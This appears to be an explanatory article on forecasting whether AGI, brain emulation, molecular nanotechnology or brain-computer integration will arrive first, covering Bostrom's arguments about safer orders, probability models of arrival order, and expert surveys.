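# Forecasting Which Transformative Technology Will Arrive First

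## The technologies being compared and why their order matters

Researchers and futurists have argued for decades about the order in which several powerful technologies will arrive. The usual candidates are artificial general intelligence, brain emulation, molecular nanotechnology and brain-computer integration, any of which could change economies and daily life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters have tried to predict the order with opinion polls, expert panels, engineering roadmaps and trend lines. They have also argued about which order would be best, since one of these technologies could make the next safer or more dangerous.

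### What the technologies are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable cognitive tasks. Developers would build it by designing and training software, without needing to copy a human brain. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) instead described general intelligence as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains, with no mention of economic value. Surveys use still other definitions, so a forecast about AGI means little without the wording of the question.

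A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a whole brain. To build one, a laboratory would scan a brain in fine detail, software would turn the images into a map of cells and connections, and a computer would run a model of each cell, connected as in the original. Bostrom argued that the builders would need to know how to model small parts of the brain, such as the different types of neuron, but not how thinking works.

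Emulation is a stricter term than simulation, a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out formally in *Whole Brain Emulation*. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates it with a model of a person built only from their diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory trace itself or report that there is none.

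The same document reserves the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, so a model of a fly's brain could qualify. For a comparison with AGI, the brain has to be human, and what the copy can do matters more than the neuron count. In an interview with the emulation researcher Randal Koene, the interviewer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose a success criterion from the 2008 roadmap, "social role-fit emulation". Roughly, this means the copy must be able to take a person's place in some social role, whether or not it is conscious.

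Uploading is the emulation of a particular person, detailed enough to preserve memory and personality. Some writers treat "uploading" and "emulation" as synonyms. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) does so, and assumes that the copy inherits the person's traits and then diverges through its own experiences. The distinction matters for order because every upload is an emulation, so uploading cannot come before emulation. A cruder emulation that nobody would mistake for the original person might come well before uploading.

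Neuromorphic AI is based on the brain's design but doesn't copy any individual brain. Its builders would study how the cortex learns or stores memories, for example, and write software that works the same way, inventing their own solutions to fill the gaps. Weak forms have existed since the first artificial neural networks, which were inspired by neuroanatomy. The form relevant here would perform as well as a person, so it would be AGI developed by a different method.

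Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, as distinct from today's nanomaterials. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a usable threshold, the "fairly general assembler". Given a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy, this machine could make many kinds of solid object, accurate to the atom.

Brain-computer integration would link a brain to a computer well enough to extend a healthy person's thinking. Electrodes or other sensors would read signals from neurons, a computer would process them, and the device would send signals back. Bostrom thought such interfaces were unlikely to lead to superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. A commenter on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post, thought it at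 least somewhat plausible that this route would come first. The commenter expected a natural progression from treating blindness and mental illness to enhancing healthy people, with medical use setting the legal precedent.

### Dates, orders and thresholds

A date forecast states when a technology will arrive, usually as a year with a probability attached. An order forecast states which of two or more technologies will arrive first, and it needs no dates. *Superintelligence* contains both. For the date of brain emulation, Bostrom gave a lower bound. He was confident in 2014 that it was at least fifteen or twenty years away, because it needs so many laborious steps that nobody had yet taken. He also thought it fairly likely that AI would arrive before emulation, even if emulation research went quickly, because half-finished emulations would give engineers enough to build neuromorphic AI. This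 order forecast depends on how one line of research feeds another, so it would stand even if every date slipped by fifty years.

Both kinds of forecast depend on the arrival threshold, the event that counts as a technology's arrival. Suppose, with invented years, that surgeons put the first brain implant into a patient in year 10, a laboratory builds AGI in year 30, and the first implant to improve a healthy person's thinking appears in year 50. Brain-computer integration then arrives twenty years before AGI if the threshold is an implant in a patient, but twenty years after it if the threshold is better thinking in a healthy person. Two forecasters could agree about all of these events and still disagree about which technology came first.

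The right threshold for a technology's arrival depends on the purpose. An investor might care about the first product on sale, but most people who have written about the order have cared about safety. For them, a technology arrives when it becomes powerful enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe. By that standard, the first implant in a patient hardly counts as arrival.

### Why some orders might be safer

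Interest in the order of arrival grew partly out of doubts that bans would work. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the means of biological warfare. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers can mount an attack.

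A technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then, so steering technological development can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. Scientists often object that steering is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology anyway. Bostrom noticed that almost nobody raises this objection when a government proposes to *increase* a field's funding. He granted, for argument's sake, that all important capabilities will eventually arrive if research continues. However, a catastrophe could end research before then.

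His main example compares superintelligence with nanotechnology. Both carry existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A well-made superintelligence could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity therefore faces both dangers in turn if nanotechnology comes first, but only one if superintelligence does.

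Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, and the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Superintelligence should therefore come first even though it is more dangerous, provided that it would remove the danger from nanotechnology.

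The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but Bostrom saw strong reasons to expect the danger to fall over several decades. The main one was that researchers would have more time to solve the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence does. If the extra years cut its risk from 20% to 8%, the nanotechnology-first route gives 0.9 × 0.92, or about 83%, and becomes the better one. The two routes are equal when the delayed risk is about 11%. On this argument, whether superintelligence should come first depends on how much a delay would reduce its risk, which nobody has measured.

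Whether it is better to reach superintelligence early also depends on how dangerous the wait is. Bostrom thought that with technology frozen at its 2014 level, an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely. Kenzi Amodei disagreed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, runaway AI is a poor candidate for it, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. Dangers that strike before AI does would then deserve more weight, which strengthens the case for reaching superintelligence early. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the hard step lies ahead, since that step may have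 been the origin of life.

All this assumes what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts future people equally with present ones. Someone who gives priority to people already alive has more reason to want nearly every technology sooner, because almost all of those people will otherwise die within a century.

### Emulation as a route to safer AGI

People have argued most about the order of brain emulation and AGI. Anna Salamon's 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, describes an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer path to AGI.

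Salamon considered how that might work. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a project could choose carefully whom to emulate and design institutions that give the copies reasons to behave. Because emulations are software, they could also run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to monitor later, less humanlike systems. Fast emulations would also supply far more research thinking per unit of computing power, which Salamon expected to favour AGI designs based on deep theoretical understanding over those that rely on brute force.

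The poll is weak evidence. Salamon gave no head count, percentage or question wording, and people who attend a workshop at a Singularity Summit are not a representative sample of experts. The poll also asked about safety, and preferring that emulation come first doesn't mean expecting it to. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a 2023 post on mapping the brain's wiring, describes emulation before AGI as an outcome that people worried about AI have traditionally considered desirable but unrealistic.

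Bostrom was less sure that it is even desirable. He conceded that people know what human minds can do, but they do not know how an emulated mind would respond to enhancements. An emulation might inherit human motives, though perhaps only if the copy is very accurate. Humans can also be selfish and cruel, especially when they have a chance to dominate the world. He also saw no clear reason why the change from human-level machines to superintelligence should be slower with emulations.

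His larger worry was that a world that gets emulation first would still face a second transition, to mature AI, because mature AI would be more powerful than emulation. The total risk on that path is the risk from emulation plus the risk from AI for a world that has survived emulation. On the AI-first path there may be only one dangerous step. Emulation is therefore the safer start only if it reduces the later risk from AI by more than the risk it adds.

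Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead over its rivals and brain emulations that run 100,000 times faster than a brain. The emulations could spend the equivalent of 50,000 years on the control problem before a rival caught up. He concluded that developing emulation first would probably make the arrival of AI safer, but that it was very unclear whether the total risk would be lower than if AI came first. He thought the emulation-first path should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about unaided humans managing AI.

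### When a push helps the rival

Even someone certain that emulation should come first has a reason to hesitate before funding it, because work on one technology sometimes tends to bring about another, which Bostrom called "technology coupling." Emulation research would produce detailed anatomical data and better models of cortical circuits, and AI engineers could use both long before anyone had a complete emulation. The likely result is neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom ranked as less safe than both emulation and ordinary AI. Its builders could copy pieces of the brain without understanding them, and the AI would not have human motives by default. Participants in a 2011 workshop reached a similar practical conclusion because they thought a push on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner.

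*Existential Risks* makes one main exception to the rule that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, based on the coupling between nanotechnology and uploading. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thinks it important to reach superintelligence through uploads has a reason to want nanotechnology early.

Commenters on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop, disagreed about how strongly emulation and neuromorphic AI are coupled. One doubted that models of single neurons would help much, since turning neurons into a mind might be as hard as turning transistors into one. Another answered that evolution has already optimised neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. A third, who admitted to knowing emulation less well, said that some parts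 of emulation research probably contribute little to neuromorphic AI and suggested that a funder could support only those.

*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* gives concrete reasons for that reply. A wiring map of the cortex would help AI builders only slightly, because it mostly records what one brain has learned and reveals the learning method only indirectly. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far more useful for safety. On the post's theory, those regions contain the circuits behind human social instincts, and designers who understood those circuits might be able to give an AI something like compassion. Marblestone and Payne make a related case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, noting that the pieces of cortex laboratories have mapped so far omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

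The reply largely answers the objection for brain mapping, but the objection remains strong for the later step of turning a map into an emulation. That step requires researchers to find out which of the brain's many details matter. The same 2023 post predicts that anyone who understands the brain that well could already build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would. If complete human wiring maps are already in storage by then, the post expresses hope that emulations and brain-like AGI would become possible at nearly the same time. It also raises the possibility that, with very good secrecy and some luck, emulations could exist for a few years before brain-like AGI does.

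Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation include pessimism about the control problem, little worry about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and a forecast that emulation and AI would arrive at close to the same time if nobody intervened. If AGI would otherwise arrive decades before emulation, extra money for emulation will not make emulation arrive first, and some of the work it funds may contribute to AGI.

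## How two uncertain dates combine into an order

Most forecasts of these technologies are dates, so anyone who wants an order has to work it out from them. Suppose a forecaster gives median dates of 20 years from now for AGI and 100 years for brain emulation. (These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) Emulation could still come first, because each median is only the middle of a wide range of possible years, and the two ranges overlap. The chance of that depends on how the probability is spread across each range and on whether progress in one field affects the other.

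### The first-arrival formula

Technology X comes first if it arrives when Y has not yet arrived. A forecaster can find the chance of this by multiplying, for each year, the chance that X arrives in that year by the chance that Y has not arrived by then, and adding up the results. This works for any two ranges of dates if the dates are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the forecaster's estimate of the other.

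The sum becomes very simple if each technology has a constant yearly chance of arriving, *a* for X and *b* for Y. Treat time as continuous, so that exact ties never happen. The chance that Y is still missing after *t* years is e^(−*bt*), and the probability density for X arriving at that moment is *a*e^(−*at*). Their product is *a*e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*), and adding it up over all times gives:

P(X before Y) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

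If a technology has the same chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 0.69 divided by that chance. A median of 20 years means a chance of about 3.5% a year, and a median of 100 years means about 0.7%. The slower technology comes first with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 3.5), or 1 in 6, although its median is five times as far away.

*Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim, 2023) gives the formula for the probability of a complete order of any number of competitors. Suppose a third technology has a median of 50 years, so that the three yearly chances are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1. The fastest comes first with probability 5/8, and the middle one then beats the slowest with probability 2/3. The chance that all three arrive in the order of their medians is therefore 5/8 × 2/3, or about 42%, which makes this the most likely of the six possible orders, though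 its probability is still below one half.

The second step treats the remaining race as if it had just begun. This is valid because, with a constant chance of arrival, the years already spent waiting don't affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. *Near-Exact Computation of Independent Chip Model Placement Probabilities for Thousands of Players* (2026), a paper on poker tournaments, uses the same property in its proof.

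The same calculation can include a catastrophe that ends research. If the catastrophe is as likely in any year as the slow, 100-year technology, the yearly chances of the fast technology, the slow technology and the catastrophe are in the ratio 5 : 1 : 1. The fast technology then comes first with probability 5/7, the slow one comes first with probability 1/7, and the catastrophe prevents both with probability 1/7. The odds between the two technologies are still 5 to 1.

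A constant chance of success is a strong assumption, because it means that a field that has failed for fifty years is exactly as promising as it was at the start. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a model of AGI dates that drops this assumption. The model starts with a chance of success on the first trial, based on how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried, and lowers it as failures accumulate. For technologies that need a long sequence of inventions, the opposite correction may matter more, since success is almost impossible at first and becomes more likely as more of those inventions are made.

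### Stages and dead ends

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the 100-year technology has a 13% chance of arriving within 20 years. That is far too high if its developers still lack most of the tools they need. Suppose instead that emulation must pass four equal stages in sequence, and that the median time to finish all four is still 100 years. The rate per stage, *m*, is then about 3.7% a year, and the chance of finishing all four within 20 years is below 1%.

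Emulation comes first only if it completes every stage before AGI arrives. AGI's yearly chance is constant, so each stage is a fresh race, which emulation wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *a*), or about 51%. It has to win four times in a row:

P(emulation first) = (*m* / (*m* + *a*))⁴ ≈ 7%

The medians are the same as before, but emulation's chance of arriving first has fallen from 17% to 7%. This drop hardly depends on the stages coming one after another. Sandberg modelled emulation as arriving only when four conditions all hold, and laboratories could work towards several of them at once. If four independent and equally hard requirements advance side by side, again with an overall median of 100 years, emulation's chance is still about 7%.

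Emulation might also prove impossible, or nobody might ever pay for it. If the chance of that is 30%, multiplying emulation's chance of arriving before AGI by 0.7 leaves about 5%. This step assumes that the 100-year median covers only the cases in which emulation arrives, but survey answers may also cover the cases in which it doesn't. *What are memories made of*, a survey of neuroscientists, asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist, and "Never" was one of the options. A respondent's 50% year should therefore already allow for failure. If the 100-year median includes a 30% chance that emulation never arrives, emulation must come sooner in the cases where it does arrive, and its chance of arriving before AGI is about 8%.

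### When the earlier median loses

In the examples so far, the technology with the earlier median was at least the likelier one to come first. Even that can fail. Suppose that three technologies, A, B and C, each have three equally likely waiting times, independent of one another:

| Technology | Possible waits (years) | Median | Mean | Chance of being first of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 4 | 5 | 10 in 27 |
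| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 6 | 5 | 10 in 27 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 in 27 |

B is more likely than not to arrive before A, even though A has the earlier median. B arrives first in five of the nine equally likely combinations of their dates. These are the three combinations where B takes one year and the two where B takes six or eight years and A takes nine.

By the same count, C beats B and A beats C, each in five cases out of nine. The three results form a cycle, so no ranking of the technologies agrees with all of them.

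The three technologies can still be ranked by their chance of coming first overall. A and B are tied, and C is behind them. C is more likely than not to arrive before B, but B is more likely than C to arrive first of the three, because its one-year wait is shorter than any wait possible for A or C. A poll that asks people which of several technologies will come first could therefore give a different ranking from a poll that compares them in pairs, even if every respondent is consistent and well informed.

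Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this paradox in 1959. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) recount in *Predictably intransitive preferences* that Steinhaus and Trybuła applied it to testing the strength of randomly selected steel bars. A bar of type A could be probably stronger than one of type B, B probably stronger than C, and C probably stronger than A. The best-known examples today are non-transitive dice, sets that can be arranged in a circle so that each die tends to roll higher than the next.

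All three chances in a circle of three independent quantities can exceed five in nine, reaching as high as 61.8%, according to *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020). The limit approaches 75% as the circle gets longer. Reporting an average and a spread for each date would not help, because three quantities with the same mean and variance can still form a circle, as in *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* (Yakusheva, 2026).

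Circles are probably rare in practice. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculated that if three pairwise chances are picked at random, they form a circle in a particular direction only about 1% of the time. Lebedev (2019), in *The Nontransitivity Problem for Three Continuous Random Variables*, proved that circles cannot arise when all three distributions belong to the same family, for many standard families. These include the bell curve and the exponential distribution, which a constant yearly chance produces.

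The reversal between A and B matters more in practice, because it can happen with only two forecasts, if their distributions have different shapes. A technology that could come from one lucky breakthrough, but will otherwise take a long time, may be more likely to arrive first even if its median date is later.

### Shared causes and spill-overs

The calculations above treat the two dates as independent, which they rarely are. A war might stop research in both fields, or an economic boom might fund both. If a war delays AGI and emulation by ten years each, both date forecasts are wrong but the order stays the same. Uncertainty that two technologies share therefore matters less for the order than for the dates.

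Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2050 for AGI and 2060 for emulation, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. If the dates are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 28 years (the square root of 20² + 20²), and AGI comes first with probability 64%. If the dates instead share most of their uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the gap falls from 800 to 800 − 2 × 0.9 × 400 = 80. Its standard deviation is then about 9 years, and AGI comes first with probability 87%.

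Neither date forecast has changed. Two forecasters could agree on every date and margin of error but still disagree about the order because one of them thinks the same events will speed up or delay both fields. If the two fields instead compete for the same budget, so that faster progress in one slows the other, the gap between their dates becomes more uncertain. With a correlation of −0.5, AGI's chance of coming first is 61%.

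Sometimes one technology is an input to another. If Y cannot exist without X, as uploading cannot exist without emulation, then X must come first, whatever the date forecasts. More often, work on X only partly helps with Y, and it starts helping before either technology is complete, as in Bostrom's example of emulation research contributing to neuromorphic AI.

In the four-stage example, suppose such a spill-over doubles AGI's yearly chance of arriving once emulation researchers have finished two stages. Emulation still has a 51% chance of finishing each of the first two stages before AGI arrives, but only a 35% chance for each of the last two. Its overall chance of coming first falls from 7% to about 3%.

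A funder might respond by doubling the speed of every stage of emulation research. Without the spill-over, that would raise emulation's chance of arriving first from 7% to 21%. With the spill-over, the chance rises from 3% to 12%, but the funding also tends to bring AGI forward, which leaves less time to prepare for it. In both cases, AGI remains much more likely to arrive first.

### When the first arrival speeds up the second

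AGI could greatly speed up research on everything else. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040, that emulation would otherwise arrive in 2090, and that AGI makes emulation research ten times faster. The remaining 50 years of work then take 5, and emulation arrives in 2045. The gap shrinks from 50 years to 5, but the speed-up can never change the order because it starts only after AGI has arrived.

However, the speed-up has a large effect on the date an expert gives for emulation. In the earlier example, the yearly chances were constant, with medians of 20 years for AGI and 100 years for emulation. If emulation's yearly chance rises tenfold when AGI arrives, its median falls from 100 years to about 29, while its chance of coming first remains exactly 1 in 6. Someone who saw only the medians of 20 and 29 years and used the first-arrival formula would put emulation's chance of coming first at 20 /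 (20 + 29), or about 41%.

Forecasting the order therefore requires estimating when emulation would arrive if AGI did not come first. Survey questions do not always include that condition. The question quoted from *What are memories made of* omits it, so two neuroscientists with the same views of their own field could give dates many decades apart if only one of them was thinking about AI.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, puts human brain emulation "decades away assuming no AGI", but perhaps only a year or a few years away once AGI exists. Both estimates are compatible with the post's view that AGI will almost certainly come first.

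Assuming a uniform tenfold speed-up is crude, because some work is hard to accelerate. The post quotes Max Schons, who doubts that AI's gains will multiply across a long chain of steps involving living tissue, where chemistry and physics limit the speed. If 10 of the remaining 50 years of work could not be shortened and AGI made the other 40 go ten times faster, emulation would arrive 14 years after AGI instead of 5.

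The length of the gap matters if people hope to use the second technology before some deadline. In the post's example, a project needs 12 months to build emulations during a global ban on further AI development. If the ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, it lasts long enough with probability e^(−12*h*). By the post's estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would shorten the project by about 0.3 months. This head start helps most when *h* is 1 in 12, and even then it would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point.

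### Scoring an order forecast

Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, can score a forecast's order separately from its dates. A pair of technologies is concordant if the forecast put the two in the order they arrived, and discordant if not. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a completely reversed one.

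Forecasts of order are harder to score when some technologies have not arrived yet. Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they call the missing dates "censored". Their usual solution is the concordance index. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) explains that the index uses only comparable pairs, those in which it is possible to tell which event happened first. The index is the share of these pairs that the forecast put in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

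Suppose that someone made these forecasts in 1990 and that it is now 2026:

| Technology | Forecast | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2000 | 2008 |
| Q | 2005 | 2003 |
| R | 2010 | Not yet |
| S | 2020 | 2015 |
| T | 2030 | Not yet |

Five technologies make ten pairs. R and T are not comparable because neither has arrived, which leaves nine comparable pairs. R and S are comparable because S has arrived and R must come later. The forecast put R before S, so that pair is discordant, as is P and Q. The other seven are concordant. The concordance is 7/9, or 0.78, and Kendall's tau on the same nine pairs is (7 − 2)/9, or 0.56.

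Five technologies give very little evidence. Someone who ranked these five at random would score 7/9 or better one time in six. The nine pairs also aren't independent, because one badly misplaced technology can make several of them wrong.

Scorers also need a rule for ties, such as two technologies forecast for the same year, and a common one is to give half credit. Sierra and colleagues found that software packages handle ties and censoring differently, so seemingly identical methods can give different scores for the same data. They warn that analysts could choose whichever version scores their own forecasts best, so a scorer should settle the rules before seeing the results.

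Concordance also measures only the direction of each predicted difference and ignores its size, which *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) criticises. A forecaster who was 51% sure that AGI would arrive before emulation gets the same credit as one who was 99% sure.

When forecasters give probabilities, the Brier score is a better test. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of coming first scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it does not.

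A low concordance does not always mean poor judgement either. In the example of A, B and C, any ranking must put at least one pair in its less likely order. Even a forecaster who knew all the true probabilities could expect a concordance of only 14/27, or about 0.52.

None of the four technologies whose order is most debated has arrived yet, so none of the six pairs among them is comparable. The first arrival will settle the order of three pairs, because it will have come before each of the others. Until then, anyone who wants to measure how well forecasters judge order has to use their forecasts about other technologies.

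## Polls that asked which would come first

Asking people which technology will come first is the simplest way to forecast the order, but researchers have rarely done it. The few polls on the subject compare brain emulation with other kinds of AI and leave out molecular nanotechnology and brain-computer integration. They also ask subtly different questions, such as which machine will first match human abilities, which will first have feelings, or which research will help most.

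### What the first human-level machine will resemble

On 16 January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, polled people attending its conference on machine intelligence. It collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. One question was how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain, and respondents circled the most likely of three options. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported 32 answers:

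| Option on the form | Answers |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (brain emulation or "uploading") | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird | 12 |

These numbers are statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If the three options were equally popular, a sample of 32 would be at least this uneven about 60% of the time. Emulation's share was 25%, but even a random sample of this size would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

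That 25% is also a share of respondents, not a probability. A respondent who thought emulation slightly more likely than the alternatives counted as much as one who was certain of it. If all 32 had given emulation a 30% chance and each of the others 35%, nobody would have circled emulation. The form did ask for probabilities when it asked which type of organisation would build the machine.

Respondents' professions made no significant difference to the type of machine they expected. However, the largest groups, in computing and in AI and robotics, had eight members each, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

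Another question was which milestone would mean that human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. Eight of the 24 written answers mentioned an emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. These respondents evidently saw emulation as relevant to the date, but they did not say what they expected to follow it. A monkey emulation could lead to a human emulation, or engineers could learn enough from it to build neuromorphic AI.

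The choice of options affects the result too. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI for *How long until human-level AI*, and a majority favoured an integrative approach over any single technique. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted this with the flat result of their own 2011 survey, but noted that the earlier survey had listed more methods. Someone who wanted to combine ideas from neuroscience with ordinary software had an obvious choice in 2009, but in 2011 had to decide whether the resulting AI would be "substantially inspired" by biology.

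A larger group has answered a more direct question on Metaculus, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). Metaculus is a website whose members give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy. The combined forecast was 1.5% from 429 people in December 2024 and 1.3% from 434 people in October 2025.

The Metaculus question resolves yes if somebody creates a functioning, lasting and sane emulation of a human before any other digital system matches people in most or all core cognitive abilities. If neither exists by the start of 2060, it resolves as ambiguous, so forecasters should consider only the cases in which at least one arrives by then. This favours the faster technology. In the earlier example, where AGI had a median of 20 years and a four-stage emulation project had a median of 100, emulation had a 7% chance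 of coming first. That chance falls to about 2% if we count only the cases in which at least one arrives within 34 years.

Metaculus members also have little reason to distinguish carefully between small probabilities. If emulation doesn't come first, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% gets 0.0025. The difference is tiny, and forecasters may not see it for decades. The combined forecast is therefore good evidence that these forecasters think emulation is very unlikely to come first, but weak evidence that the chance is 1.3% rather than, say, 4%.

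### Which research will contribute most

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a larger survey that people sometimes read as a forecast of which technology will arrive first. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They first asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing it, and respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked.

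| Group | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% |

Overall, 29% of respondents ticked whole brain emulation. It tied with evolutionary algorithms, well behind cognitive science (48%), algorithms from computational neuroscience (42%) and artificial neural networks (40%). Emulation was the only option on which the groups differed significantly. Of the AGI conference group, 46% ticked it, but none of the most cited authors did.

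None of the 29 people who replied favoured emulation, but if they were a random sample of the full hundred, or of a larger population like them, up to about 10% of that population could have favoured it. Even so, chance cannot explain the gap between zero and 46%. About 33 of the 49 or so votes for emulation came from the AGI group, so the overall figure of 29% depends mostly on how many people from that group took part.

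These answers don't show which technology respondents expected first, because research on one approach can contribute to a machine built by another. For example, someone who expected emulation research to help engineers build neuromorphic AI first had good reason to tick emulation. Müller and Bostrom asked the question to make respondents think about what the machine would require before guessing its date, and to see whether people who favoured different approaches gave different dates. They found no relevant correlation between approach and date.

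In 2011, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, held a two-day workshop after its annual summit. Participants discussed the link between emulation research and neuromorphic AI at length, and thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before brain emulation. The institute acknowledged in its report that the way it had gathered their opinions had many shortcomings.

In reply to the doubt that models of single neurons would help AI engineers much, one commenter on the report noted that some parts of the brain are simpler than others. Engineers could probably simulate those parts long before the whole brain, and a working part might be useful on its own. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that getting some capabilities out of the brain is much easier than completing an emulation. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems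 would help AI developers without producing an emulation.

The argument is plausible, but it holds only if there is a long interval between useful parts and a complete emulation. A convincing emulation of a small mammal might attract a lot of money, and if the remaining work were mostly scaling up, human emulation could follow before AI developers had made much use of the findings. The workshop's conclusion therefore depends partly on how long the last stages would take, which nobody could measure in 2011.

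### Which computer will first be conscious

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four said they had no specific expertise.

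By definition, a digital mind also had to be able to be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. The questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), tested whether respondents understood the definition. The correct answer included a human brain emulation that could experience the same things as a biological human, but not an AI described only as able to do virtually all economically useful tasks.

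Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possibilities for the first digital mind, including that none would ever exist. They separately estimated whether each type of system could be conscious in principle.

| Type of system | Chance of being first (median) | Chance of being first (mean) | Chance that some such system could be conscious (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 50% | 47% | 70% |
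| Brain simulation | 15% | 18% | 88% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum systems | 10% | 12% | 85% |
| No digital mind ever | 20% | 25% | – |

Respondents rated brain simulation the most likely type to be conscious in principle, but far from the most likely to be first. Many based their answers about which would be first more on current investment than on which systems they thought could be conscious. Machine learning systems already exist and attract enormous sums, whereas past brain simulation projects had missed their goals and seemed likely to struggle for funding. One respondent thought brain simulations would be first only if machine learning stalled.

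Some respondents thought AI might speed up emulation, but help that comes only after AGI cannot change which of the two arrives first. Others pointed out that a catastrophe could end research before the slower technologies arrive. This possibility reduces the chance of emulation most if emulation needs many stages, because it would then probably arrive far in the future, if at all.

One argument against machine learning was that developers might never give such systems the kind of self-monitoring that accompanies experience, even if they could in principle. One respondent thought the "other" category was most likely to come first, because it might contain the only digital minds that people can create.

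The 15% is the chance that brain simulation will produce the first digital mind, which is different from the chance that emulation will arrive before AGI. A respondent could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and emulation in 2080, but still give brain simulation a high chance of being the first digital mind because they believe machine learning systems can never be conscious. The 15% is therefore compatible with the much lower figure on Metaculus, where the rival to emulation only has to be as capable as a person.

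### Digital minds before AGI

Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that the first digital minds would be created before AGI. They defined AGI here as AI that equals or beats people at almost all economically valuable tasks, not just cognitive ones. The median of 64 answers was 27.5%, and the mean was 31%. Many respondents answered at or near zero, and another group clustered around 50%, so the median describes neither group well.

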